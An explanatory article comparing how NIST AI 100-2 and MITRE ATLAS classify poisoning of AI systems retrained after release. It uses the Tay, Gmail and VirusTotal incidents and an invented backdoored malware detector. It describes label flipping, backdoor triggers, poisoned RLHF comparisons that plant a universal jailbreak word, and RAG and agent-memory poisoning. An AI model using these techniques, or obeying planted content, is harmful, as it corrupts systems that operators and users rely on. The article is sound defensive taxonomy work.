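# How NIST, MITRE ATLAS, OWASP and ENISA classify poisoning of systems that keep being retrained

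## What does it mean to poison a system that keeps being retrained?

In a data poisoning attack, the attacker adds, removes or alters a machine-learning system's training data or its labels so that the model learns what the attacker wants. Many systems keep learning after release from their users' messages, votes, corrections and uploads, so anyone who can use such a system may also be able to write part of its training data. Security researchers usually class poisoning as an attack on training, even though that suggests something done on the developer's premises before release.

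Four bodies publish widely used classifications of these attacks. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) issued *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025) as NIST AI 100-2, a taxonomy and glossary meant to give later standards and practice guides a common language. MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation, publishes *ATLAS*, a catalogue of the aims and techniques of attackers on AI systems, with case studies, to help defenders describe or anticipate an attack step by step. OWASP, a non-profit foundation for software security, publishes short lists of the most serious risks so that developers know what to deal with first. ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, publishes reports on threats to AI systems and on countermeasures, to guide policymakers and the organisations that build or run such systems.

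### Three attacks on systems already in use

Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot that talked with people on Twitter, on 23 March 2016. Users soon got it to post racist and sexist messages, including a denial of the Holocaust. Microsoft attributed the messages to the bot's learning. "As it learns, some of its responses are inappropriate," the company said in a statement reported in *Fortune* the next day (Ingram, 2016). According to a Wikipedia article reproduced by the AI Incident Database, Microsoft suspended the account within 16 hours, after more than 96,000 tweets, and blamed a coordinated attack.

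Tay is the best-known case of poisoning after release, but a rather shaky one, because it is unclear how much Tay learned from its users. The examples in BuzzFeed News' *How The Internet Turned Microsoft's AI Chatbot Into A Neo-Nazi* show that users dictated many of its worst posts through a "repeat after me" function, which involves no learning. An article in the engineering magazine *IEEE Spectrum*, also held in the AI Incident Database, argued that Tay both repeated posts on demand and picked up some of the language, which it then used unprompted. In the article's example, a user innocently asked whether the comedian Ricky Gervais was an atheist and got a reply about totalitarianism and Hitler. MITRE goes further and treats the repeat function as the means by which attackers skewed Tay's training data. One odd reply cannot establish that Tay learned from users, since it could have assembled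 the reply from text it had before release, and outsiders cannot settle the matter without Microsoft's logs.

*Attacks against machine learning* (Bursztein, 2018) describes, from the defending side, how some of the most advanced spammer groups reported huge numbers of spam messages in Gmail as "not spam". Each report acts as a label. If the filter learns from enough false labels, its boundary between spam and legitimate mail moves in the spammers' favour. Bursztein counted at least four large attempts between the end of November 2017 and early 2018, but did not report that any succeeded.

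Vassilev and colleagues give a different account of the Gmail attack. They place it at about the time of Tay and say the attackers sent millions of emails to mislead the classifier. An attacker who sends an email supplies an example for somebody else to label, while one who reports an email supplies the label. The two accounts may concern separate campaigns. If they concern the same one, Bursztein's deserves more weight, because he was writing about a filter he calls "our classifier".

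The third incident, which MITRE dates to 2020, involved VirusTotal, a service where people upload suspicious files for antivirus companies to examine. Researchers at the security company McAfee noticed an unusual rise in reports of one ransomware family and found that many samples had arrived within a short time. All had the same compile time, and their code was between 74 and 98 percent similar. Somebody had put one original file through *metame*, a tool that rewrites a program's code, and uploaded the altered versions. Most of these files would not run, but several antivirus vendors began to classify them as the ransomware. MITRE concludes that the files had poisoned the data used to train the vendors' models.

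That record shows broken files with a ransomware label, but not that real ransomware evaded a detector. A reader might infer that it did from *Adversarial Machine Learning*, which summarizes the uploads as an attempt to make detectors misclassify the family. MITRE's entry names no attacker and cites no published source, so the motive is a guess. Somebody trying out the tool could have left much the same traces.

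The attackers did not need to break into anything. They used a Twitter account, some mailboxes and an upload form to attack products that were already in service. Vassilev and colleagues note that in all three incidents the attackers made their samples after the first release and counted on later updates. They still classify all three as poisoning, which in their scheme occurs at training time. This is consistent, but explaining why requires a few definitions.

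### Stages of learning and stages of a product's life

In the training stage, a program fits a model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, to data. To train a spam filter, for example, the program works through labelled messages and adjusts the weight the filter gives to each word. In the deployment stage, the fitted model processes new inputs, so the spam filter sorts incoming messages.

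Data poisoning happens during training. Nelson, Barreno and colleagues gave an early demonstration in 2008 on SpamBayes, a statistical spam filter. An attacker who controlled only 1 percent of the training messages could make the filter useless, and a more focused version stopped a victim from receiving particular emails.

In model poisoning, the attacker changes the model's parameters, or an update to them, instead of the training data. For example, the attacker might obtain a finished model file and alter its parameters before passing it on.

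A backdoor is learned behaviour that stays hidden until an input carries the attacker's trigger. Both kinds of poisoning can plant one. Vassilev and colleagues trace the idea to a 2017 experiment called BadNets, in which researchers added a small patch to some training images and gave those images a label they had chosen. The trained classifier then assigned any image with the patch to that class. The attacker has to act twice, first on the training data and later on the input that triggers the backdoor.

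Evasion alters an input so that the model gets it wrong, without changing the model itself. Bursztein gives another example from Gmail, which displayed only the last copy when the same attachment part appeared several times in an email. A spammer added an invisible first copy full of reputable domain names, hoping the filter would count them in the message's favour. Unlike the spammers who clicked "not spam" to try to change the filter, this spammer was trying to get one kind of message past the filter as it stood.

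Lifecycle stages belong to a different scheme, which divides a product's life into phases. MITRE uses six: business and data understanding, data preparation, model engineering, model evaluation, deployment, and monitoring and maintenance. When a developer trains a model once and never updates it, all training comes before release, so "at training time" and "before release" describe the same attacks.

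When a system keeps being retrained, the stages of learning don't line up with the phases of the product's life. A mail filter, for example, is trained again during what a project manager would call maintenance, while the previous version of the model continues to sort mail. A message that arrives on a Tuesday is a deployment-stage input that day and may be training data by the end of the month. The word "deployment" adds to the confusion because it is used for both a stage of learning and a phase of the product's life.

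The VirusTotal case shows how this can mislead a reader. AVID (2023), a public database of AI vulnerabilities, assigns the incident to the lifecycle stage "Data Preparation". That is defensible, since somebody was preparing data for the next version of a detector. But most project plans put data preparation near the beginning, well before release. An analyst who looked for the attacker there would check the original data set and miss the bad files coming in through a public upload page. A taxonomy's stage label is meant to show when an attack happens, but an analyst can work out the date from it only if he or she also knows when the model updates.

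### How a released model changes

The most familiar method is scheduled retraining. The operator collects operational data (whatever the system takes in or produces during use) and refits the model every week or month on a data set that includes the recent data. This is called feedback-driven retraining when the labels or rewards come from the system's own outputs or from users' reactions, such as clicking "not spam".

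Bursztein's advice to defenders assumes this kind of cycle. He recommends limiting how many examples any one user can contribute, running the new classifier beside the old one on the same traffic to see how much has changed, and holding back any version that fails on a curated "golden" set of attacks and normal content. The last two checks require a pause between training a model and releasing it.

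Online learning removes most of that pause because the system updates its model as each input or small batch arrives. Users may therefore encounter the changed behaviour before any engineer has examined it. Vassilev and colleagues describe Tay as working this way, updating in real time from its conversations.

Test-time adaptation adjusts a released model's parameters using the same inputs the model has to classify, without labels that give the correct answers. For example, a camera system that runs into fog might shift its internal averages to suit foggy pictures.

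Federated learning trains a shared model without gathering everyone's data in one place. Each participating device computes an update from its own data and sends it to a server, which combines the updates into a new version of the model. A dishonest participant can either feed false data to the unaltered program on the device (data poisoning) or send the server a false update (model poisoning).

### The five moments of an attack

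Whatever the method of updating, a poisoning attack that succeeds passes through five moments:

1. The attacker submits data, or in the federated case perhaps an update.
2. The system stores it, with a label if it needs one.
3. A model update uses it.
4. An input triggers the changed behaviour.
5. Harm follows.

Up to the second moment, the defender can solve the problem by deleting the bad records. After the third, those records have influenced the model's parameters, so deleting them from storage no longer repairs the model in service. The fourth depends on the type of attack. If the poisoning has damaged the model generally, almost any ordinary input can bring it about, but a backdoor takes effect only when its trigger appears, which may be months later or never.

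The time between these moments varies widely. The table compares Tay, assuming it did learn from its users, with a hypothetical malware detector that its operator retrains on the first of each month using the previous twelve months of uploads.

| Moment | Tay, if it learned from users | Detector with monthly retraining (invented) |
|---|---|---|
| Submission | Users tweet abuse at the bot | 3 March: the attacker uploads harmless files that contain an odd string of code |
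| Storage | Almost at once | 3 March, with the label "harmless" a few days later |
| Update | Within hours at most | 1 April; release on 8 April, after tests |
| Trigger | Another user asks an innocent question | 20 June: the attacker sends out real malware with the same string |
| Harm | An offensive public reply, seconds later | From 20 June, until somebody notices the infections |

For Tay, the whole sequence fits inside 16 hours. On the other reading of the incident, users only dictated sentences that Tay repeated, so the second and third moments never occurred and the incident was misuse of a badly chosen feature. The public sees the same tweet either way, but the remedy differs, because users could still have dictated sentences if Microsoft had frozen Tay's learning.

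An investigator could reasonably date the attack on the detector to 3 March, when the attacker made the upload; to 1 April, when the model first learned the wrong behaviour; or to 20 June, when the attacker acted again and the first infection occurred, 109 days after the upload. NIST classes this as a training-time attack, which fits 1 April, although customers were using the product throughout.

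The detector's tests in early April might well have missed the backdoor. Vassilev and colleagues note that when poisoning lowers overall performance, standard measures such as accuracy usually reveal it. A backdoor can leave those measures unchanged, and a golden data set will reveal this one only if it contains malware with the attacker's string.

Repair is harder than it may appear, because the model is trained on the poisoned files repeatedly. With a twelve-month window, files from 3 March are used in twelve successive refits, from 1 April to 1 March of the following year. If an operator discovers the infections in late June and restores May's model, that model is poisoned too. The last clean version is March's, and restoring it helps only until the next refit on 1 July, when the detector will train on the same files again unless somebody has found and removed them.

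## Where does NIST AI 100-2 place poisoning after release?

NIST AI 100-2 classifies all poisoning under the training stage, even when the attackers are ordinary users of a released product. It has no separate category for systems that keep learning after release. This classification is consistent if "training stage" means any period in which a program fits a model's parameters to data, but the document never states this explicitly, and some of its wording suggests that training ends before a product goes into use.

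### The four axes

The March 2025 edition contains one taxonomy for predictive systems, such as spam filters, and another for generative systems, which produce text or images. The authors classify attacks on predictive systems along four axes:

1. the learning method, such as supervised or federated learning, and the stage of learning at which the attacker mounts the attack;
2. the attacker's goal, which may be to make the system useless to other people (an availability breakdown), to make it produce the errors the attacker wants (an integrity violation), or to extract information about the training data or the model (a privacy compromise);
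3. the attacker's capabilities, meaning what he or she can control or reach;
4. the attacker's knowledge of the system, which ranges from complete (white-box) through partial (gray-box) to little or none (black-box).

An attacker can pursue the same goal during training or deployment. For example, an attacker can make a service useless by poisoning its training data, or by sending the finished model inputs that take an unusual amount of time and energy to process. NIST AI 100-2 notes that the effects of such an availability attack usually appear in deployment, whichever stage it begins in.

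Poisoning doesn't require much knowledge either. In label flipping, the simplest black-box method, the attacker submits examples with the wrong labels and doesn't need to know anything about how the model works. The spammers who reported their own messages to Gmail as "not spam" did much the same thing. Ruining a model this way may take a large share of the training data.

Only the first axis concerns time. In section 2.1.1, Vassilev and colleagues define the training stage as the one in which an algorithm learns the model, and the deployment stage as the one in which the model makes predictions about new, unlabelled data. They list data poisoning and model poisoning as training-time attacks. As deployment-time attacks they list evasion, availability attacks and privacy attacks such as membership inference, in which the attacker works out whether a particular record was in the training data.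 Someone responsible for a live product who consulted only the deployment-time list would find no poisoning on it. Section 2.3, which covers poisoning at length, also defines it as a training-stage attack.

### Do the real cases contradict the definition?

All the real cases of poisoning in NIST AI 100-2 involved products in service. Section 2.3.5 covers Tay, the Gmail spam filter and VirusTotal, and attributes all three cases to the risks of online learning. If "training stage" means the work a developer does before release, section 2.3.5 contradicts section 2.1.1.

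NIST AI 100-2 also begins section 2.3.5 by saying that poisoning is difficult in the real world because the attacker needs control over the training process. That claim is too strong for the cases that follow. The spammers had no control over how or when Google trained its filter. They controlled some of the data, which is all that NIST's definition of data poisoning requires.

An example in section 2.3.1 helps to show what NIST AI 100-2 means by training. It concerns detectors of cyberattacks on industrial control systems. A plant's normal sensor readings drift over time, so operators often retrain the detector on data from the running plant. An attacker can imitate the signals of corrupted sensors while the operator is collecting that data, and the retrained detector then misses real attacks. Vassilev and colleagues place the imitation "at training time" and the missed attacks "at deployment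 time", although the plant is running throughout. Training time must therefore mean when the detector is being fitted to data, and deployment time when it is classifying new data.

NIST AI 100-2 classifies this example as availability poisoning, which is questionable. A detector that overlooks the attacker's own intrusion makes exactly the error the attacker wants, which better fits NIST's definition of an integrity violation.

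The glossary partly supports the same reading of "training". It defines the training stage as one in which "a model learns parameters that minimize its error against an objective function". Release is not part of this definition, so every later refit qualifies. The entry for poisoning attacks refers back to this stage. However, the glossary's definition of the deployment stage differs from the one in section 2.1.1. The glossary defines it as the stage in which a model is "deployed into a live or real-world environment for use", which sounds like a phase of the product's life.

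Under these two entries, a mail filter that is retrained weekly is in the deployment stage all year and also in the training stage for a few hours each week. However, NIST AI 100-2 treats the stages as alternatives in Section 2.1.1 and states that during deployment "the ML model is already trained".

NIST AI 100-2 has no glossary entry for online learning and doesn't list it among the learning methods in section 2.1.1, even though it blames online learning for every incident it describes. It seems to use the term for any regular updating. It describes Tay as updating in real time, but the antivirus vendors who used VirusTotal's files may well have retrained their detectors in batches. Bursztein's advice to test each new filter before releasing it would make little sense for a filter that learned from every message on arrival. The difference matters to operators because they can inspect a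 batch before training on it.

The best evidence for the wider meaning of "training stage" is that NIST AI 100-2 places knowledge base poisoning outside that stage. This attack targets retrieval-augmented generation, in which a program looks up documents in a database and passes them to a language model with the user's question. An attacker can plant a document in that database after release, so that the model answers certain questions falsely. Researchers on a project called Phantom showed that a single planted document can be enough. NIST AI 100-2 discusses the attack under indirect prompt injection, which it classes as an attack at inference time, when a finished model is producing output.

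False spam reports change the Gmail filter's parameters at its next update, while the document planted in the database never changes the language model. Classifying the two attacks by whether they happen before or after release would group them together despite this difference, because in both, outsiders corrupt data after release.

This taxonomy places poisoning attacks in the training stage because they work by changing what the model learns, so the definition is compatible with the real cases.

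This still doesn't quite match NIST AI 100-2's description of the axis as the stage "when the attack is mounted", because "training-time" describes how the attack takes effect, not when the attacker acts. In the invented malware detector, the attacker uploaded files on 3 March, but no training run used them until 1 April. The same gap can occur before a product's first release, since someone may tamper with a web page months before a developer copies it into a training set.

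Read this way, the label helps an operator choose a defence. Vassilev and colleagues note that preventing availability poisoning during training may be preferable to detecting it in testing or deployment, and they describe several methods. One, introduced by Nelson and colleagues, adds each new example to the training set and discards it if the model's accuracy falls. Another trains several models and combines their predictions by vote, which limits the damage if poisoned examples have corrupted a few of them. An operator who retrains every month has to apply such protection every month, because a clean test result before the first release doesn't cover data that arrives later.

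NIST AI 100-2 has two names for the axis. It is the stage of the "learning process" in section 2.1, but the stage of the "ML life cycle process" in the executive summary, and the abstract has "life cycle stages of attack". The OECD's catalogue of AI policies also used the life-cycle wording when it listed the report in May 2026. A reader who knows the taxonomy only from such a summary could easily assume that training-time attacks belong to an early phase of a project.

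### What the attacker has to control

For a system that keeps learning, classifying an attack by capability is often more informative than classifying it by stage, because it directs an analyst's attention to the points where an attacker can get in. NIST AI 100-2 lists six capabilities for attacks on predictive systems.

| Capability | What it means | Attacks that use it |
|---|---|---|
| Training data control | The attacker can insert or change some training examples | Data poisoning, including backdoors |
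| Model control | The attacker can change parameters, or send false updates in federated learning | Model poisoning |
| Testing data control | The attacker can alter inputs to a deployed model | Evasion; triggering a backdoor |
| Label limit | The attacker can supply examples but cannot choose their labels | Clean-label poisoning |
| Source code control | The attacker can change the learning algorithm's code or the libraries it relies on | Some backdoors |
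| Query access | The attacker can send inputs and see the model's answers | Black-box evasion, attacks on speed and energy use, privacy attacks |

The label limit is a restriction on the attacker. NIST AI 100-2 explains it with a case much like the VirusTotal incident, in which attackers submit files to a threat-intelligence platform and antivirus signatures supply the labels. A Gmail user who clicks "not spam", by contrast, supplies the label directly. Both are training-time attacks, but in the first case the defender needs to decide how far to trust the automatic labels, and in the second how much weight to give any one account.

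The NIST scheme lists query access and training data control separately. For a model that never changes, they are also separate in practice, because anyone can query it without affecting what it learns. If Tay learned from its conversations, however, every user had both capabilities, because each message was also a possible training example. An analyst can record both under the NIST scheme, but the scheme does not indicate that one may come with the other. For any system that learns from operational data, it is worth checking which public inputs end up in the training set.

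A backdoor attacker usually needs to control both the training data, to plant the behaviour, and the testing data, to supply the trigger. Vassilev and colleagues call backdoor attacks the only ones in the literature that require control of both. An attacker can also introduce a backdoor by controlling the source code, particularly when a company pays somebody else to train its model.

NIST AI 100-2 classifies backdoors as poisoning, and therefore as training attacks, because the model would ignore the trigger if it had not learned to respond to it. But the attacker's second action, presenting the trigger, is an attack on a deployed model, and by itself it looks a lot like evasion. In a technique called poison forensics, investigators start with an attack they have detected in deployment and trace it back to the training examples responsible. For the invented malware detector, this would mean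 starting from the infection on 20 June and finding the uploads of 3 March. The operator would need to have kept those files and some record of where they came from.

Some attacks that the taxonomy lists under deployment also begin with poisoning. In property inference, the attacker queries a trained model to learn something about its training data as a whole, such as the proportion of records with a sensitive attribute. Vassilev and colleagues cite research showing that poisoning the data first can make this more effective. They classify the result as a privacy attack and discuss privacy attacks only at deployment time. In a system that retrains, a suspicious series of queries may therefore be the second stage of an attack that began with poisoned uploads.

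### False updates in federated learning

NIST AI 100-2 treats federated learning as a learning method and classifies most attacks on it as model poisoning. A participant who sends the server a false update is using model control, which makes this a training-time attack. The classification is the same if the participant's device is a years-old phone running the previous version of the model.

NIST AI 100-2 also states that data poisoning is possible under every learning method, so a participant who only falsifies the data on a phone is carrying out data poisoning rather than model poisoning. The server may be unable to tell the difference, because it receives an update either way.

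NIST AI 100-2 describes model poisoning in three ways, and some fit a participant in federated learning better than others. In section 2.1.1, the attacker "controls the model and its parameters", which exaggerates the power of one phone among thousands, because the server combines the phone's update with all the others. In section 2.3.4, the attacker tries to modify "the trained ML model", which suggests that training is over. The glossary's description, "modifying the training process itself", is the closest fit because a dishonest participant interferes with training that is still going on.

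NIST AI 100-2 reports that most backdoors planted through updates fade if the compromised devices stop taking part regularly, so an attacker may have to keep interfering for some time. Many of the defences it describes run on the server, which tries to identify malicious updates and exclude them when it combines the rest. Determined attackers can shape their updates to get past these defences.

### Generative models and user feedback

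The taxonomy for generative systems also separates attacks on training from attacks on a finished model at inference time. NIST AI 100-2 describes training as often consisting of pre-training, in which the model learns general patterns from vast amounts of data, and fine-tuning, which adapts it to a task or a style of behaviour. Poisoning at either step is a training-time attack.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a common form of fine-tuning. People compare the model's answers, a second model learns from the comparisons to predict which answers people prefer, and the developer trains the first model to give answers that the second scores highly. Vassilev and colleagues warn that attackers can poison the comparison data because developers may gather it from many people. A successful attacker could plant a word that works as a universal jailbreak, so that any user who includes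 it in a request gets past the model's restrictions.

That comes close to poisoning by users after release, but NIST AI 100-2 does not discuss a chatbot whose developer keeps training it on the ratings that customers click. Its example of RLHF is the training of InstructGPT, an OpenAI language model, for which people wrote comparisons while the model was being built. The closest it comes to continued training is a diagram of the life cycle of a model open to the public, in which a loop marked "Iteration" sits alongside monitoring and later improvements. The document uses this diagram to organise defences against malicious prompts, but not in its discussion of poisoning.

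Later training on customers' ratings would fit easily under fine-tuning, and poisoned ratings would then count as a training-time attack. This is a reasonable extension of the scheme, but the document does not state it. Its only example of a chatbot poisoned by its users, Tay, does not help much because it appears in the taxonomy for predictive systems.

The layout may also lead readers to focus on suppliers and overlook feedback from users. For generative systems, NIST AI 100-2 discusses poisoning mainly in a section on supply chain attacks. Its examples include expired web domains that an attacker buys and fills with false content, and ready-made models that contain a backdoor. These risks are serious, and a backdoored model can harm an organisation that does no training itself. But a company that checks all its suppliers may still be training on feedback from hostile customers.

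### Changes between editions

The division into two stages is older than the current document. In a draft taxonomy that the current series replaced, NIST (2019) referred to security challenges in the "training and testing (inference) phases of system operations". That wording suits a retrained system rather well because it makes training part of operations.

In March 2023 two of the current authors, Oprea and Vassilev, published a draft of the first edition for public comment. It already had the same four axes, including the life-cycle wording, and the same main kinds of poisoning. It had no section on poisoning in the real world and no separate taxonomy for generative systems, so both were added within the next two years. The timeline in Digital Policy Alert's *Published updated NIST Guidance on Adversarial Machine Learning Threats* dates the final version of the first edition to 4 January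 2024 and the current edition to 24 March 2025. The real incidents, which happened after release, may fit the definitions so loosely because they were added later to a scheme that did not mention release.

The 2025 revision did not change the learning stages. In slides for a talk that spring, *AI Risk and Threat Taxonomy*, Vassilev (2025) listed the main changes as an index of attacks and new material on generative systems, including agents and supply chains, and still showed training and deployment as the only learning stages. He described the taxonomy as "maintained annually" and included a placeholder for a further edition, dated "202X". NIST's page for Vassilev and colleagues lists no newer edition. It records a corrected file in April 2025 and, in June, an error that NIST intends to fix in a future revision.

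## Where does MITRE ATLAS place poisoning after release?

ATLAS classifies poisoning, like other attack techniques, by tactic, meaning the attacker's immediate aim, rather than by stage of learning or by whether it happens before or after release. Poisoned training data fits best under Persistence, which means keeping a hold on a system. Only the countermeasures in ATLAS are labelled with lifecycle phases. In July 2026 MITRE rewrote its main entry on poisoning to include manipulated feedback, but the entry still omits the simplest method, which is to submit feedback as a user of the product.

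### Tactics instead of stages

ATLAS has 16 tactics, which are an attacker's aims. They include Reconnaissance (gathering information about a target), Initial Access (getting into the system) and Impact (disrupting the system or destroying confidence in it). Each technique is a way of pursuing one of these aims and has an identifier, such as AML.T0020 for poisoning training data.

In the July 2026 release, a technique's entry contains a description, the kinds of system it applies to (predictive, generative or agentic AI, or an organisation's ordinary computers) and a maturity rating of Feasible, Demonstrated or Realized. T0020 is rated Realized. Entries have no field for a stage of learning or a lifecycle phase.

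ATLAS lists what attackers do, and the operator does the retraining, so ATLAS has no separate technique for the moment when a model update uses the bad data. NIST's "training-time" label, however, refers to that moment.

Any timeline the tactics seem to form is that of an attack, not of the model's life. CIRCL's *MITRE ATLAS Attack Pattern*, a copy of an earlier release kept by Luxembourg's computer incident response centre, stores each technique's tactic in a field named "kill_chain", a security term for the sequence of steps in an attack. An attacker can pursue Persistence against a model still in development or one that has been in service for ten years.

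MITRE defines Persistence as keeping access to a system through interruptions such as restarts and changed credentials, and says attackers often leave behind poisoned training data for this purpose. The category suits retrained systems well in one respect, since poisoned data can remain after a model is replaced. In the invented malware detector, restoring March's clean model helped only until July because the attacker's files were still in the training data. A security team that thinks of those files as a foothold will know to remove them before the next retraining.

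Persistence describes what the attackers wanted less well. The Gmail spammers had no access to Google's systems to preserve. They had mailboxes and wanted their spam to get through. Tay's users wanted the bot to be offensive. In both cases, any lasting effect came from the data and was not the attackers' aim. An analyst who takes the tactic's definition literally may start by looking for an intruder when there may not be one.

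### What changed in July 2026

In the July release, MITRE changed the name of T0020 to "Training Data Poisoning" and rewrote its description. The earlier text still appears as *Poison Training Data* in D3FEND, MITRE's companion catalogue of defensive techniques. It described an attacker who modified data or labels to embed a weakness in the model, which a trigger later activated. This mostly described backdoors and fitted Tay poorly, because nobody needed a secret trigger to make the bot misbehave.

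The new description is broader. The attacker may add, remove or change examples, alter labels or annotations, or "manipulate feedback and data-collection processes". Besides backdoors, the results may include targeted errors, biased or unsafe behaviour and a general decline in performance. MITRE notes that the behaviour may remain in the model after the poisoned data is no longer accessible.

The mention of feedback is the most important change for systems that keep being retrained. A false "not spam" report is manipulated feedback, so the Gmail attack now clearly fits the wording. Under the old text, an analyst would have had to argue that a spammer who supplies a new label is "modifying" an existing one.

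However, the entry's last paragraph, on how the attacker gets poisoned data in, became narrower. The old version listed two routes, compromising the supply chain and poisoning the data after gaining "Initial Access to the system". The new version keeps the supply chain but replaces access to the system with access to "a training pipeline", the software that collects data and fits the model to it. The new wording hardly covers someone with an ordinary account, whom the old wording might just have covered.

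Another case in ATLAS illustrates pipeline access. In 2020 an outside researcher could register for an account on a private code repository belonging to Clearview AI, a facial recognition company, because the company had misconfigured it. The repository contained production credentials and keys to cloud storage. MITRE comments that a malicious person with access to the training data could have caused any misclassification they wanted.

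The supply-chain case concerns large data sets that consist of lists of web addresses. Researchers found that they could buy enough expired domains to poison ten popular data sets of this type. The attack works because the material at an address may change after someone compiles the list and before a developer downloads the material for training. Downloading it again for each refit gives the attacker another opportunity.

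Neither case resembles a person clicking a button in a mail program. However, MITRE writes that attackers "may" use these routes, so the list need not be complete. One could also argue that users supply data. The ATLAS entry on supply-chain attacks through data covers labels as well as examples, including tampering with the output of an outside labelling service. Users who correct a model's mistakes do similar work without pay, so extending the entry to them seems fair, but MITRE mentions only hired labellers.

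Other parts of ATLAS come closer to describing poisoning by an ordinary user. The AI Model Access tactic includes reaching a model indirectly through a product and using that access to put data into it. However, the matching technique, AI-Enabled Product or Service (T0047), describes only what the attacker may find out about the model and does not mention that the model may be trained on the attacker's input. Physical Environment Access (T0041) covers attackers who can reach the place where a system gathers its data and influence the model by changing what it gathers. This would fit NIST's example of an attacker who imitates corrupted sensor signals in a plant. ATLAS does not describe the same kind of interference by a user who types into a feedback form.

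### Publishing poisoned data is now a separate technique

The July release also introduced AML.T0115, Publish Poisoned AI Artifacts. It covers attackers who publish poisoned data sets, models or agent tools (software that lets an AI agent act on other systems), hoping someone will adopt them. The attacker may create something new or alter a legitimate version, then distribute it through a public repository.

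Earlier releases listed T0020 under two tactics, Resource Development and Persistence. The cloud-security company Wiz gives both on its page *Poison AI training data*, last edited in January 2024, and so does PromptRiskDB, a third-party site that reproduces the old description. Resource Development covers attackers who create, buy or steal things for later use. This includes publishing a poisoned data set, which T0115 now describes directly. Persistence fits what remains in T0020 better than Resource Development does.

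The separate entry also makes a supply-chain attack easier to date. The attacker publishes a data set (T0115), the victim acquires it (AI Supply Chain Compromise, T0010), and the victim's model learns from it (T0020). Years may pass between the first step and the last. Poisoned feedback skips the first two steps because the attacker publishes nothing and the victim's own product collects the data.

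MITRE gives the publication of poisoned data sets a maturity rating of only Demonstrated, but rates Training Data Poisoning as Realized. This suggests that the real attacks behind the higher rating involved data that reached a model in some other way, as in the Tay and VirusTotal cases. The difference could also come from how carefully MITRE has reviewed old and new entries, so this is weak evidence.

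For checking these changes, the dates on individual entries are more reliable than the one in the July file's header. The header says the file was last modified on 27 May 2026, although T0020 and T0115 are both dated 31 July. One cross-reference in the file still uses T0020's old name.

### Related entries

Several other ATLAS techniques involve poisoning or similar damage. This table lists each technique with the tactics whose definitions best fit its description.

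| Technique | What the attacker changes | Best-fitting tactic | Does a model have to learn from it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training Data Poisoning (T0020) | Data, labels, feedback or the way data is collected | Persistence | Yes |
| Poison AI Model (T0018.000) | The model's parameters | Persistence or AI Attack Staging | No, if the attacker edits them directly |
| Erode AI Model Integrity (T0031) | The model's performance, using hostile inputs | Impact | Unclear |
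| Erode Dataset Integrity (T0059) | The usefulness of a data set | Impact | No |
| RAG Poisoning (T0070) | Documents that a language model looks up | Persistence | No |
| AI Agent Context Poisoning (T0080) | An agent's memory or current conversation | Persistence | No |

Poison AI Model overlaps with Training Data Poisoning. MITRE's entry for Poison AI Model includes direct changes to a model's weights (its parameters), but also "training the model on poisoned data" and further fine-tuning. The easiest way to separate the two entries is by who runs the training. If an attacker downloads a model, trains it on false data and passes it on, Poison AI Model fits. Training Data Poisoning fits better when an attacker supplies the data and the unsuspecting operator trains the model. This distinction is an interpretation, since MITRE doesn't state it explicitly.

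AI Attack Staging, the second tactic given for Poison AI Model, covers preparations for an attack on a model, and its definition includes "poisoning the target model". This fits a backdoor, which the attacker exploits only later. ATLAS lists the later action separately, as Insert Backdoor Trigger (T0043.004), so an analyst can record planting the backdoor and triggering it as separate actions with separate dates. However, the entry for the trigger refers only to Poison AI Model, so a reader who starts there could overlook user uploads as the source of the backdoor.

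Erode AI Model Integrity is harder to interpret. The attacker uses adversarial inputs to degrade a system's performance and reduce confidence in it over time. Those inputs might change the model, if it learns from them, or they might cause repeated mistakes by an unchanged model. The public would see poor results either way, but the operator has to repair the model and its data in the first case, and block the inputs or train a more robust model in the second.

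Erode Dataset Integrity covers harm that can occur before any training. It targets the people who use a data set, making them lose trust in it or waste time correcting it. The broken files on VirusTotal could have caused this harm even if no antivirus model had ever learned from them. In that case, the attack would have succeeded at storage, one of the five moments.

RAG Poisoning is MITRE's name for what NIST calls knowledge base poisoning. In AI Agent Context Poisoning, the attacker adds instructions to an agent's stored memory or to a conversation it is still using. MITRE gives the example of an agent in a shared Slack channel, where one malicious message can affect how the agent treats everyone else. Neither attack requires changing the model's parameters, although it is debatable whether stored memory counts as a form of learning.

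Persistence is a broad tactic that covers both a false spam report and a planted document, because either can outlast the session in which an attacker submits it. An operator therefore can't tell from the tactic alone whether to retrain a model or just delete a file. The technique's description indicates which is needed, so an analyst should record the technique as well as the tactic.

### Retraining appears in the countermeasures

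ATLAS assigns each of its countermeasures, which it calls mitigations, to one or more of the six lifecycle phases. The phases indicate when a defender should act, not when an attacker does. The assignments for poisoning are uneven.

| Mitigation | Phases before deployment | Deployment and later phases |
|---|---|---|
| Sanitize Training Data (M0007) | Business and data understanding; data preparation | Monitoring and maintenance |
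| Validate AI Model (M0008) | Model evaluation | Monitoring and maintenance |
| Control Access to AI Models and Data at Rest (M0005) | All four | None |
| Maintain AI Dataset Provenance (M0025) | Business and data understanding; data preparation | None |
| Memory Hardening (M0031) | Model engineering | Deployment; monitoring and maintenance |

MITRE acknowledges most clearly in its Sanitize Training Data entry that training can continue after release. It advises defenders to clean data before training and "recurrently for an active learning model". In research, "active learning" usually means that a program chooses which examples people should label next. MITRE probably means any model that keeps learning, since cleaning data repeatedly makes sense for all of them and the entry includes the monitoring and maintenance phase. But an operator who refits a spam filter every month and knows the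 narrower meaning might conclude that the advice doesn't apply.

The same entry recommends a content policy that removes material such as explicit or offensive language. This could have helped with Tay, but it would not stop a false "not spam" report, which contains no offensive words, or the harmless-looking files that planted a backdoor in the invented malware detector.

Under Validate AI Model, MITRE suggests testing for backdoor triggers and watching for drift, a gradual change in the training data or in the patterns the model is supposed to learn. Drift can be a sign of poisoning, but in NIST's example of the plant it is also the normal reason for retraining, so a drift alarm alone isn't enough to tell an attack from wear and tear.

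The ATLAS mitigation Control Access to AI Models and Data at Rest includes limiting access to training data to approved users. This is sensible for a fixed data set on a company's server. If customers' reactions become labels, however, every customer can add to the training data, even when the operator restricts who can read or edit it.

MITRE's choice of phases is most awkward for Maintain AI Dataset Provenance, for which it lists only the two earliest. This mitigation means keeping a detailed history of where the data came from and how it later changed, which poison forensics depends on. The two phases are enough if a company treats every monthly refit as a new round of data preparation. But a company that follows the phases in order might stop recording sources at release, when strangers begin to contribute data.

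MITRE gives fuller advice for protecting an agent's stored memory. Under Memory Hardening, it recommends recording the source of every update, keeping known-good versions, watching for unusual bursts of changes and rolling back suspicious records. It assigns this work to phases that run through deployment and maintenance. An operator who retrains on user feedback needs the same measures for the training data.

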